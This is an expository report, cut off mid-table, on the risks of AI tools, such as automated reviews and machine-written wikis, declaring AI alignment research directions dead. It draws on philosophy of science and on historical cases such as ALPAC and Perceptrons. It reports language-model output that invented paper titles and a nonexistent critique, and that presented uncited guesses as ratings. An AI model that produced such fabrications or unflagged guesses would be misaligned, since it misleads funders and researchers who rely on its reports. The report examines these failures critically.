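# Risks of AI tools that declare alignment research directions dead

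## What it means to call a research direction dead, and how AI tools do it

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. A research direction, or agenda, is a line of work that spans several papers or teams and shares a method or an aim. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a short overview of the field by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, starts with value learning, which means teaching a model objectives that match human ones. It then covers scalable oversight, which means keeping a model aligned when people cannot practically check its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a more official overview, covers directions ranging from risk assessment to the design and verification of trustworthy systems.

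Alignment research has more directions than people and money to pursue them, so someone has to decide first which ones deserve further effort. This sorting is called triage, a term borrowed from medicine. Tools built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, now do part of it by summarizing papers and by grading and ranking lines of work. Some of their output amounts to a "dead label", a statement that a direction is refuted or no longer worth work. People issued dead labels long before these tools existed, and still do. A correct label saves researchers from repeating work that cannot succeed, but a false one can end work on a direction that would have repaid further effort. When many readers consult the same tool, a false label can do this in many places at once.

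### Six meanings of "dead"

Researchers call a direction "dead" in at least six situations, only some of which are reasons to stop working on it. There seems to be no standard scheme for telling them apart, so the one in this table is reconstructed from how people talk in reviews of the field and in the arguments underneath them.

| What happened | Example | A reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or counterexample refuted it | Hilbert's plan to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means, which Gödel's theorem of 1931 ruled out | Yes, for the exact claim refuted |
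| It failed a test | A lie detector built for one language model misses the lies of a larger one (an invented case) | Yes, for the conditions tested |
| A simpler method, the baseline, beat it | In 2025 sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few readable features, lost to a plain classifier at spotting harmful requests | Yes, for that use |
| Tools or computing power are missing | Mathematical guarantees of safe behavior need formal models of the physical world that nobody has built | A reason to wait |
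| The team or its funding left | OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 | No |
| It carries on under another name | Recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, became one tool in a larger plan | No |

Refutation is the strongest ground on the list and also the narrowest. A proof can refute a claim that people following a direction relied on, but it cannot refute the direction itself, which is a method or an aim. Gödel's result ruled out Hilbert's plan as Hilbert had stated it, but the techniques mathematicians developed for the plan became proof theory, which people still work on.

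When a method fails a test or loses a comparison, the result applies only to the tasks, models and conditions tested. Whether losing to a baseline should end the work also depends on what the work was for. The plain classifier is the better choice for detecting harmful requests, but a researcher who wants to know how the model arrives at its answers won't learn that from the classifier either.

If the tools or computing power that a research direction needs are missing, a funder may well be right not to fund it this year. The funder would then want to know what has to exist before the direction is worth reconsidering, and a verdict of "dead" with no explanation omits that information.

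A research direction can also seem dead because the people working on it have left. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and closed it within a year. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, an annual list of research directions, a reader questioned how the list described the team's fate. The reader recalled press reports that the central people had left, and that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had complained that the company was not providing the computing power it had promised. A reviewer answered that the agenda was "alive in other parts of the community", and the reader agreed. A company's failure to provide promised computing power is not evidence about whether the method works. But researchers sometimes leave because they have stopped believing in the idea, and a record should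 then give their reasons, which are evidence.

The same list describes recursive reward modeling as "supposedly not dead" because OpenAI plans to build it as one tool among others. Someone who counted papers under the old name would see the direction declining.

### How the field keeps track of itself

The list has come out every year since 2023. Its makers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the work and spend only an hour or two on each entry. They began by complaining that existing maps of alignment research were mostly too old to guide anyone, and that the field had almost no common knowledge of what everybody was doing, what people had abandoned and why, or what they had only renamed. They guessed that their first edition contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

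*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists about 70 agendas and some 800 links, up from about 200 links in 2023. The reviewers treat an agenda as a loose bundle of work that may share a method, an aim, or just a group of collaborators. A paper can belong to several agendas, and an agenda can span many organizations. The reviewers put agendas with no public output in the past year at the bottom of the list, above a "Graveyard" for those they know to be inactive. Before demoting most of these agendas, they asked the people involved whether the review had missed anything.

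So the Graveyard records inactivity, and most of its entries are teams. The Graveyard in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed that year; the agent foundations group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a note that some members continue elsewhere; the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team"; and many people who had left OpenAI. The 2025 Graveyard has two entries: half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and "Science of Evals", the study of how to test models, which the reviewers qualified with "but see".

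The 2025 list of active work includes research directions that had earlier been declared dead, which shows how little those declarations had settled. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, has ten recent outputs on the list. Weak-to-strong generalization, the Superalignment team's best-known line of work, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, has four. The 2024 edition had also listed Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", the supervision of a model through its written reasoning, among the agendas without public output. A year later, chain-of-thought monitoring, which is nearly the same idea, had seventeen outputs.

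The reviewers used language models for part of the 2025 edition. Software collected about 3,300 candidate links, and a language model then discarded the irrelevant ones and assigned the rest to agendas, with "systematic omissions". The reviewers loosened the filter, checked by hand everything that passed, and reclassified the papers themselves. They also tried to have a model rebuild the taxonomy from the papers up. The results "weren't very good", and they are now looking at more advanced methods, which is sensible after one failed test. They warn that absence from the list is not strong evidence that a paper or researcher is irrelevant.

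The reviewers had asked some sixty people to look over the draft, but invented material still got through. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that prototypes neglected alignment ideas, pointed out that three of its listed outputs had correct links but made-up titles. The critique listed against its approach did not exist, and the link to it was a placeholder. The false critique matters more here than the false titles, because a decision to label a direction dead would be based on critiques, and there are few real ones to offset a fake. The reviewers describe technical critiques as "somewhat rare" and think their own coverage of them is probably severely lacking.

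The pressure to automate comes from people who have seen the automation fail first-hand. They estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year and expect that eventually nobody will be able to sensibly make such a list by hand, even with help from language models. One of them mentions plans to update the list continuously instead of once a year.

### The Longterm Wiki

The Longterm Wiki is already a fully automated reference of this sort. It covers AI risk and related subjects, and language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, wrote all of it. Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), created the wiki and also helped build the website for the 2025 Shallow review. The wiki is meant to help funders and others decide where to put money and effort, and a basic page costs three to six dollars to produce. It is relevant here as an example of such a tool,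 but it is not a reliable source about alignment.

Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Research Agendas* opens with a table that rates organizations by tractability, roughly how much progress further effort is likely to produce. Anthropic and Redwood Research get "High", and DeepMind gets "Medium". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to get a model to report what it knows, gets "Low (fundamental problem)", and MIRI gets "Low (fundamental theory)". OpenAI's Superalignment work is marked "N/A (team dissolved)".

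None of the cells contains the word "dead", and "Low" is a weaker claim. But a funder with a fixed budget who sees "Low" beside one organization and "High" beside another may not consider the difference between "Low" and "dead".

The ratings have no citations. Gooen has warned readers that Claude estimates many of the wiki's percentages and letter grades, and that any without a citation may well be the model's guesses. The page's metadata include grades for the page itself, including 6.8 for rigor and 7.5 for completeness. They also include a to-do list of sections to complete, which names "How It Works" and a "Limitations" section with six placeholders.

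Regular maintenance of the wiki stopped in May 2026, and QURI is also winding down its active work. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, QURI's founder announces a move to Google DeepMind and names three projects that will keep running and two that will close. The wiki is in neither group. The page with ARC's rating was last edited on December 28, 2025.

Newer tools of the same general type are easy to find, although they are not made specifically for alignment. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a one-page idea for an "LLM wiki", a body of notes that a language model writes and keeps up to date. Six independent open-source versions appeared within thirty days, according to *The OSS and Content Matrix That Exploded* (2026). One version, *LLM Wiki* (lucasastorian, 2026), released that same month, automatically searches the whole collection for stale claims and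 contradictions. A machine-written assessment on the site that lists it includes the lack of human review as a weakness. If someone loaded it with alignment papers, it would mark research claims as out of date, which is a large step toward labeling a research direction dead.

### From papers to label

Together, the wiki's pages and the Shallow reviewers' account of their software suggest that the tools get from papers to a label in five common steps: retrieving documents, summarizing them, classifying the direction, grading it and displaying the result. Each step can add its own error. As an illustration, if each step were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a mistake in an early step affects the later ones.

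Retrieval can miss relevant work, and a later step can easily treat the empty or thin results as a sign of inactivity. The 2025 reviewers searched for "alignment" and caught papers on the indexing of sequences, an unrelated topic, while some academics who work on the intended problem call it "steerability". One researcher asked the 2024 reviewers to replace "Altair agent foundations" with "Dovetail research", a name not yet public, so that people searching later could find the work. The same edition left out Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI could have something similar. The reviewers put the section back after he commented that he was still working on this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study based on 17 interviews with specialists, started from the observation that many of the field's ideas and opinions exist only in people's heads and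 in lunchtime conversation. The reasons a group gave something up are probably often unwritten too.

Summaries drop the details that limit a claim's scope. "Did worse than a simple classifier at spotting harmful requests" becomes "did worse than simple methods", and then "does not work", though neither cut looks false on its own. Researchers have measured how often language models make such cuts. Summaries can also introduce plain mistakes, as AE Studio found. In a small example, the wiki page gives two figures for the money raised by Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024: $2 billion in its opening table and $1 billion in a diagram further down.

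Classification requires deciding what kind of thing a document is, and then what state the direction is in. The Shallow reviewers, working partly by hand, listed a comment by the researcher Nate Soares as a critique of guaranteed safe AI, the program that seeks mathematical guarantees, although Soares had written in the comment that it only restated the idea. A reader pointed this out in 2023 and again in 2024. The second decision can also go wrong. The wiki's label "N/A (team dissolved)" mistakes the end of a team for the end of a subject, even though, according to the same page, Leike went on to lead a team at Anthropic whose work includes weak-to-strong generalization. This decision is even harder because agendas are loosely defined. When one agenda covers dozens of papers, a result against one method can be counted against all of them.

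The wiki grades the tractability of ARC's work "Low" because the problem is fundamental, which suggests that it is hard but doesn't show that anyone has tried and failed to solve it. Whether a hard problem deserves another researcher also depends on how valuable a solution would be and how many people are already working on it, and a tractability grade covers neither. Lower down, the page mentions ARC's own report that its conceptual progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022, and elsewhere it says that fundamental progress on the problem has been limited. A reader who sees only the table cell can't weigh those two statements against each other.

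Displaying a label strips away its reasons and date, and can add emphasis that nobody chose. The wiki's diagram groups agendas by time horizon, with AI control, which is near-term work, in pale green, ARC's problem in pale yellow, and agent foundations in pale red. Most readers will read these colors as a traffic light. A label's age is harder to see, because on a page that is no longer updated, the label looks the same a year after a model writes it. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that Grokipedia, the much larger machine-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, appeared not to have updated any article since April 24, 2026, and that xAI had made no announcement.

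Gooen has also suggested having another language model go through the wiki and summarize the parts of interest. That would summarize the label a second time. The new summary will probably keep the word "Low" because it is short, but the warning that the label may be a guess is in a forum post, which nothing in particular would lead the second model to read.

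## Three views on whether a tool should issue verdicts

Such mistakes may only show that the tools need improving, but they also raise the question of whether a tool should label research directions dead at all. There are three main answers. A tool could record verdicts, so that anyone who looks up a failed direction finds it marked as dead. It could describe a direction without judging its future. Or it could report the evidence, the conditions under which that evidence was obtained, and a probability of success, and leave the decision to people.

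Nobody seems to have argued these positions against one another in print. The reasons for recording verdicts come mostly from computer scientists who build models that rank research ideas, while the reasons for withholding them come from philosophers of science, most of whom wrote about physics long before language models existed. Applying either set of reasons to dead labels in alignment is this report's own inference.

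### The case for recording

Alignment has few researchers, and they are spread across many agendas. Gavin, one of the makers of the Shallow review, gave rough staff numbers for many of these agendas in its first edition in 2023. Perhaps 80 people were trying to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside models. Ten were studying how structure forms in a network during training, four were studying how language models interact, and two or three were working on ways to detect when a model fakes the measurements people use to check it. If one member of a four-person team spends a year on something that others have already tried and dropped, that uses a quarter of the team's working time for the year.

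Gavin also wrote that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning little to stop it from slipping back, and that its active agendas had changed completely in five years. Nobody seems to have counted how often newcomers repeat failed work, but in a field that changes so fast they can easily do it without knowing.

A supporter of recording verdicts can add that researchers already pass them on in conversation, and would keep doing so if the tool issued none. People who aren't part of those conversations can't hear the verdicts or dispute them, but they could at least correct a written label that gives a reason and a date.

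AI systems add to the shortage of researchers because they produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes systems that generate hundreds of candidate methods for a single scientific goal. Running hundreds of experiments is not feasible, so the candidates need a filter, usually another language model that grades ideas for qualities such as novelty or excitement. Mule and colleagues object that an idea can be novel and well argued and still not work. They instead train a small model to predict, given a research goal and two competing ideas, which idea will score higher on a benchmark, a standard test with a numerical result.

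*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system of this type and argues that its predictions could reduce wasted work. Many promising ideas in AI research fail, and researchers can find out which ones only by implementing them, which uses a lot of labor and computing power. Trying the likelier ideas first would reduce this waste, even if the predictions were only somewhat better than chance. People learn to make such predictions through long experience, and in a small comparison the trained system did better than a panel of experts.

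The problem is much older than AI. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" while testing each one takes a lot of time, energy and money. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) starts from that passage.

These arguments support ranking methods, but declaring an agenda dead is a stronger judgment. When one of these models ranks one method above another, the lower-ranked method remains available and may still beat a third. Declaring an agenda dead dismisses dozens of methods at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The models also learn from leaderboards and tables of results, which show which method performed better. No leaderboard shows whether theoretical work has brought anyone closer to controlling a system smarter than its makers. Supporting verdicts on whole agendas therefore means assuming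 that separate failures form a pattern and that a model can recognize it without a leaderboard. That seems plausible for narrow families of methods, but much less so for an agenda like agent foundations.

### What a failed test leaves open

*Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), by the physicist Pierre Duhem, sets out the logical part of the case for withholding verdicts. A physicist needs many assumptions besides the hypothesis under test, both to derive a prediction and to read the instruments that check it. If the hypothesis H and the other assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O does not happen, then at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. Logic alone does not establish which one, so the failed prediction does not prove that H is false.

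Duhem's main example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and form light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that someone who measured intensity by potential energy instead could keep Neumann's proposal and accept Wiener's result.

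The same thing can happen in alignment. Suppose the lie detector that fails on a larger model works by reading the model's internal activity. It may fail because models have no consistent internal sign of lying, or because the team that built it used poor training examples, read the wrong layer of the network, or labeled honest mistakes as lies. A summary that counts the paper as evidence against lie detection blames the idea, though the team's mistakes could also explain the result.

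Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess where an illness is from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each piece. Machine-learning researchers are somewhere in between, since they can often change one component, rerun the experiment and see what difference it makes. Duhem's argument is weaker where a team has done this, but it applies in full to a paper that reports a single failed setup.

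Jean-Baptiste Biot spent years repairing Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, while Augustin Fresnel kept producing experimental evidence for waves. Biot gave up when Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the opposite of what the projectile theory implied. Duhem thought that physicists could still have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result, so logic did not force Biot to stop. But he did not conclude that physicists may keep any theory they like. He thought that going on would have shown a lack of "good sense". *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit* (Shaw, 2021) argues that the role of good sense in Duhem is to tell scientists when to stop working on a theory, not which theory to believe.

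Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and does not come to everyone at the same time. Vanity also clouds it, because physicists tend to judge their own systems more leniently than other people's. A language model might have an advantage here because it has no career to protect, but it learns from papers written by people who do.

### Lakatos on programs that advance and programs that decline

The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked how people should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research program. A program has a hard core of assumptions that its followers refuse to give up, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. Failed predictions are therefore routine, and a program should be judged by what the adjustments produce. In a 1971 paper, Lakatos called a program progressive as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and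 degenerating if its followers can only explain, after the event, facts discovered by chance or by a rival program. When a rival progressively explains more, scientists can shelve the older program.

*Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1970) gives Niels Bohr's model of the atom as an example of both phases. For years the model produced repeated successes, even though its foundations were inconsistent. Later its followers began to patch it. When a formula for the light emitted by two-atom molecules turned out wrong, they replaced the term m² with m(m + 1), which matched the data but did not follow from the theory. Wave mechanics then explained the patches and solved problems that Bohr's followers could not approach.

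Lakatos denied that anyone could apply this test quickly or by machine, even though counting new predictions against patches looks like something a tool could do. He wrote that there can be "no instant - let alone mechanical - rationality" in such judgments, because people find out which results were decisive only long afterward. Thomas Young claimed that his double-slit experiment of 1802 decided between the particle and wave theories of light, but physicists agreed only after Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules seemed to trail its rival for decades, until the explanation of Brownian motion in 1905 put it ahead. Lakatos concluded that scientists should not discard a young program merely because it has not yet overtaken a powerful rival. That advice would protect most alignment agendas, since so many are only a few years old.

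Lakatos's own record shows how hard the judgment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts a case study that his follower Peter Urbach wrote with his active help. Urbach judged that the program that attributed group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating, compared with the rival program that attributed them to heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the supposedly degenerating program took the lead. The entry includes the case because it is embarrassing, so it shows that an expert verdict can fail badly, but not how often.

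Lakatos's test also fits alignment imperfectly. Many agendas have no hard core, and many aim to produce a working method more than a prediction. A tool that applied the test would first have to decide what counts as a new fact for, say, weak-to-strong generalization.

### Feyerabend and Laudan

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos who often argued with him, went further in defending ideas under attack. Motterlini (2007), in *P. K. Feyerabend*, traces this to a principle of tenacity that Feyerabend held from early on, which says it is rational to keep working on a theory despite its difficulties. Scientists do this all the time with theories they like. Feyerabend observed in *Against Method* that the usual way to deal with a respected theory's known problems is to forget them and carry on. A tool will reproduce that double standard if it lists the failures of an unpopular direction but has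 no such list for the popular one because nobody wrote it down.

Feyerabend also thought that abandoned alternatives help scientists test the theory that replaced them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, by the late 1960s he held that scientists should construct and defend as many alternatives as possible, because this gives them the best chance of finding out where the accepted theory is wrong. On this argument, when a tool wrongly labels a direction dead, people lose both the direction and a source of objections to whatever direction is in fashion.

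According to Duerr and Fischer, the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. The two call for different rules, and the distinction bears directly on the wording of labels. A scientist may pursue an idea without believing it, to find out whether it deserves belief. Scientists also work with models they know to be false, such as Thomas Schelling's simple model of how neighborhoods become segregated, because they learn from them.

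Calling a research direction "dead" conflates the judgment that its claims are refuted, which concerns acceptance, with the judgment that it is no longer worth work, which concerns pursuit. Evidence for one may be weak evidence for the other. A tool that finds strong evidence against a claim can justifiably report that the claim is probably false, but it needs further premises about the resources the work needs, the alternatives, and what people might learn before it can tell anyone to stop.

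*Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) describes and then criticizes Laudan's rule for pursuit, which is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it progresses faster than all its rivals at solving problems. Because the rule depends on the speed of improvement, a newcomer with few results can qualify ahead of an established tradition that has stalled. A tool could try to estimate that speed, but for a direction that three people work on part-time, the estimate would mostly reflect the small number of researchers.

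### When an idea is worth pursuing

Philosophers have returned to this subject in the past few years, and most now treat it as a matter of costs and benefits. Duerr and Fischer compare it to health economics, in which planners decide which treatments to fund from a limited budget. Researchers weigh the cost of pursuing an idea against the expected gain, which depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the work is to achieve them. Duerr and Fischer want competent people to compare the likely strengths of each idea, such as explanatory power or coherence, consistently from case to case, but they don't expect an exact calculation.

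A crude calculation shows why a direction's chance of success is not enough to judge it by. Suppose one direction has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 units, another has a 60% chance of producing something worth 5, and each costs 2 to fund. The expected gains before costs are 5 and 3, so the first is the better one to fund. A tool that ranked the two by their chance of success would put it far behind the second.

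Research that fails can also be worth doing. From the 1980s until the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the planned collision experiments whether they found the particle or ruled it out. Some alignment work is similar, since convincingly showing that an oversight method cannot work would be useful to anyone relying on it. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to experiments, where feasibility matters alongside the likely gain and the chance of success.

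Timing complicates such judgments. *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new research program cannot have had much success before anyone has developed it, so its success so far is a poor basis for deciding whether to develop it. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues from cases in physics that the experimental situation strongly determines what is worth pursuing, and can make unattractive models worth the effort. In alignment, the experimental situation changes with every new generation of AI models, so a label that was right two years ago may be wrong now.

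### Does any idea ever die?

Critics can fairly ask whether funders can use this view. If a program in decline may always recover, no amount of failure counts against continuing it, and the view gives no guidance on when to stop. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised this with Lakatos early on, saying that unless he gave criteria people could use at the time, he had told them nothing. Feyerabend, who welcomed this conclusion, argued that Lakatos's standards had no practical force without a time limit, and Lakatos had set none.

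The *Imre Lakatos* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Feyerabend's argument as a dilemma. If funders apply Lakatos's standards strictly and cut off every degenerating program, they will kill some that would have made a great comeback. If nobody has to act on the standards, they are hard to tell apart from "anything goes". The entry compares this second case to a police force that may describe people as criminals but can never arrest them.

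Lakatos replied in the 1971 paper that his critics had confused appraising a program with advising people what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided he does not deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, as long as the players don't deceive themselves about the risk. For the same reason, he wanted the scores of rival programs always on public display, which people who favor recording could also support.

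Lakatos wrote that people who stay with a degenerating program can do so mostly in private. He said journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money, though the encyclopedia's summary says he gave grant-giving agencies no advice. He conceded in a footnote that such decisions take common sense and may be controversial.

This answer works better for theorists than for experimenters. A salaried mathematician can go on in private for decades, but a foundation's refusal ends the work of a team that has to train large models. Once a funder acts on an appraisal, it is no longer distinct from advice. Lakatos left no developed answer to Feyerabend's dilemma, which also applies to a tool whose readers include funders. The encyclopedia's entry, revised in June 2026, still calls the dilemma an open problem for his method.

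Critics can fault a line of work without predicting that it will fail. *Sins of inquiry* treats scientific pursuits as practices with norms for asking and answering questions, and holds that critics have grounds to object when researchers break those norms. A tool built on this idea might report that nobody working on a direction has answered a published objection in three years. Readers could check this claim, and the researchers could fix the problem.

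### The case for reporting odds

Lakatos wanted an honest public score, with the decision left to the players. This is close to the view that a tool should report evidence, conditions and a probability. The conditions let readers see which of Duhem's auxiliary assumptions a test depended on. The probability lets them weigh the tool's estimate against their own stakes and aims. A doctoral student with three years to spend may reasonably reject a direction with a 5% chance of success, while a foundation with fifty grants to give would fund it. People can also check a probability later if the tool gave it for a definite event and date. There is no agreed test for whether a direction is "dead", so it is hard to check whether a tool that uses the word was right.

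Lakatos rejected an earlier version of this idea. In the 1970 paper he described a group of Cambridge philosophers who gave up on proving theories and proposed that an honest scientist should state, for each theory, the evidence and the theory's probability given that evidence. He thought Karl Popper had refuted this proposal by showing that, under very general conditions, every theory has a probability of zero whatever the evidence. Popper's argument concerns universal theories, which make claims about unlimited numbers of cases. It does not apply to a forecast such as "within two years, some method of this type will beat a plain classifier on these five tasks", which can have any probability and which somebody can settle. However, a forecast narrow enough to settle may leave out most of what people wanted to know about the direction.

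The more practical objection is that busy readers will treat a low probability as a verdict. A program officer with 200 proposals and a week to read them will probably look at the number, skip the conditions and cut everything under some threshold. There seems to be no direct study of how research funders read such figures, but the stated plans of people who build rankers lend the objection some support. Mule and colleagues want their model to reduce the number of ideas people implement by shortlisting the stronger ones. An idea that just misses the shortlist is dropped whether the tool gives it a 30% chance or labels it dead.

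In some uses, no person sees the number. Wen and colleagues suggest that their system could serve as a reward model, so that its scores would train another AI system to generate better ideas. The generator would then learn to stop proposing the types of idea that score badly. Nobody would reject these ideas or know that they were missing, so people would no longer be making the decision, even though nobody had chosen to abandon that principle. A defender of reporting odds would have to rule out such uses or deliberately keep some low-scoring ideas in the pool.

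### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over checkable facts, such as how often abandoned ideas return to productive use. Suppose that continuing with a failed direction wastes an amount c, that dropping a good one loses a net value v, and that everyone obeys the label. If a fraction r of the directions labeled dead would have repaid further work, the labels do more good than harm only if (1 − r)c > rv, or r < c/(c + v). If v is twenty times c, r must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Supporters of recording must believe that revivals are rare or that most of them are worth little.

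People also disagree about whether the record of failures is good enough to judge from. If researchers seldom publish negative results, or publish them without describing the conditions they were obtained under, even a perfect reader could not tell a hopeless direction from an unlucky one. That would be a reason to doubt a tool's probabilities as well as its verdicts, since both would be based on the same incomplete record.

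Whether language models read that record correctly, including the limits of each result, is a separate question. If they read it better than hurried people do, the case for withholding verdicts is much weaker, because the people who would otherwise judge the record also make mistakes.

The effects of labels also depend on whether they change what people study. If researchers ignore them, false labels do little harm and true ones save little work. If nearly everyone follows the same labels, true ones save the most work, but a false one leaves almost nobody studying the direction, so the mistake might not be discovered.

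The last disagreement is over whether errors can be found and undone. When a tool wrongly marks a direction as promising, people try it, fail, and correct the record. Wrongly marking a direction as dead is harder to correct, because the people who could have disproved the label work on something else, and the lack of new results looks like confirmation. Someone who thinks this can be avoided by dating the labels and paying people to test a sample of them has much less reason to fear recording verdicts.

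## Three publications that turned funders away from lines of AI research

In 1966, a committee's report turned US agencies away from machine translation. A 1969 book of mathematical proofs came to symbolize the failure of neural networks, and a 1973 survey by one applied mathematician preceded cuts to AI research in Britain. The writers mostly assessed other people's work, though the committee also ran some tests of its own. All three lines of research later returned, which is partly why people remember these cases, so they can't show how often declaring a line of research dead is a mistake. They do show how a judgment can change between its publication and the funding decisions that follow.

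### Machine translation and ALPAC

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded machine translation research for about a decade when the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

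ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation strictly, as a computer turning foreign text into useful English without any human editing. Nobody had yet translated general scientific text this way, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" that anyone would. In one test it cited, readers of raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing recovered some of the lost speed and comprehension, but edited machine output cost the Air Force's translation unit $36 per thousand words, against $33 for an outside translator. The government also had no shortage of translators. The employment service in Washington had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

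These findings concern usefulness, need and timing. The committee did not conclude that machine translation was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was convinced that fully automatic translation would work one day, but he thought researchers lacked basic knowledge and nobody could guess how long it would take to get it. The committee agreed that it was wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", as long as nobody justified the work by its practical benefits.

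It then recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, "including experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". Funders were to judge this work as science. The second was the improvement of ordinary translation, through nine kinds of practical study on matters such as cost, delays and dictionaries. In a statement printed at the front of the report, Pierce estimated that computational linguistics needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centers. An official of the academy explained there that Pierce had written the statement because people feared the report, "read in isolation", might end support for this field as well.

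Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC in *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose" and counted only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. According to Hutchins (1996), the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years. The public and other scientists took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in the field.

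People largely forgot the first recommendation. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) quotes someone who reread the report for a survey and found a positive message they "had forgotten — if I ever knew". Even Hutchins, who wrote his article to remind people what the report contained, lists the nine practical studies as the committee's final recommendations. He omits the recommendation on computational linguistics, which is on the same page, and treats Pierce's statement as an attempt to make up for its absence. If a language model learned about ALPAC from later accounts, its training data would probably contain the word "hopeless" far more often than the recommendation.

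Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation* that the field revived in the 1980s, with the first operational systems and new designs that still mostly relied on hand-written rules. In the 1990s researchers turned to statistical methods, which learn from large collections of texts paired with their translations. Neural networks replaced those methods in the 2010s, and Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Language models now routinely translate scientific papers into readable English without human editing, which meets ALPAC's definition of machine translation. Hutchins thinks the committee was right that the systems it saw were poor, but he faults it for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies. He says the United States fell behind while Europe and Japan made progress.

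### What "Perceptrons" proved

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. People train the network by adjusting the weights when it gives a wrong answer. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the best-known early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a study of what such machines can and cannot compute.

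The example people usually remember is "exclusive or" (XOR), which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit has inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold θ, so that it switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs off it stays off, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first input on it switches on, so w₁ > θ.
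- With only the second input on it switches on, so w₂ > θ.
- With both inputs on it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all four conditions, and no amount of training can make the unit work.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a network that solves the problem with one extra unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit receives each input with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input directly with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2.

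| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit | Sum reaching the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
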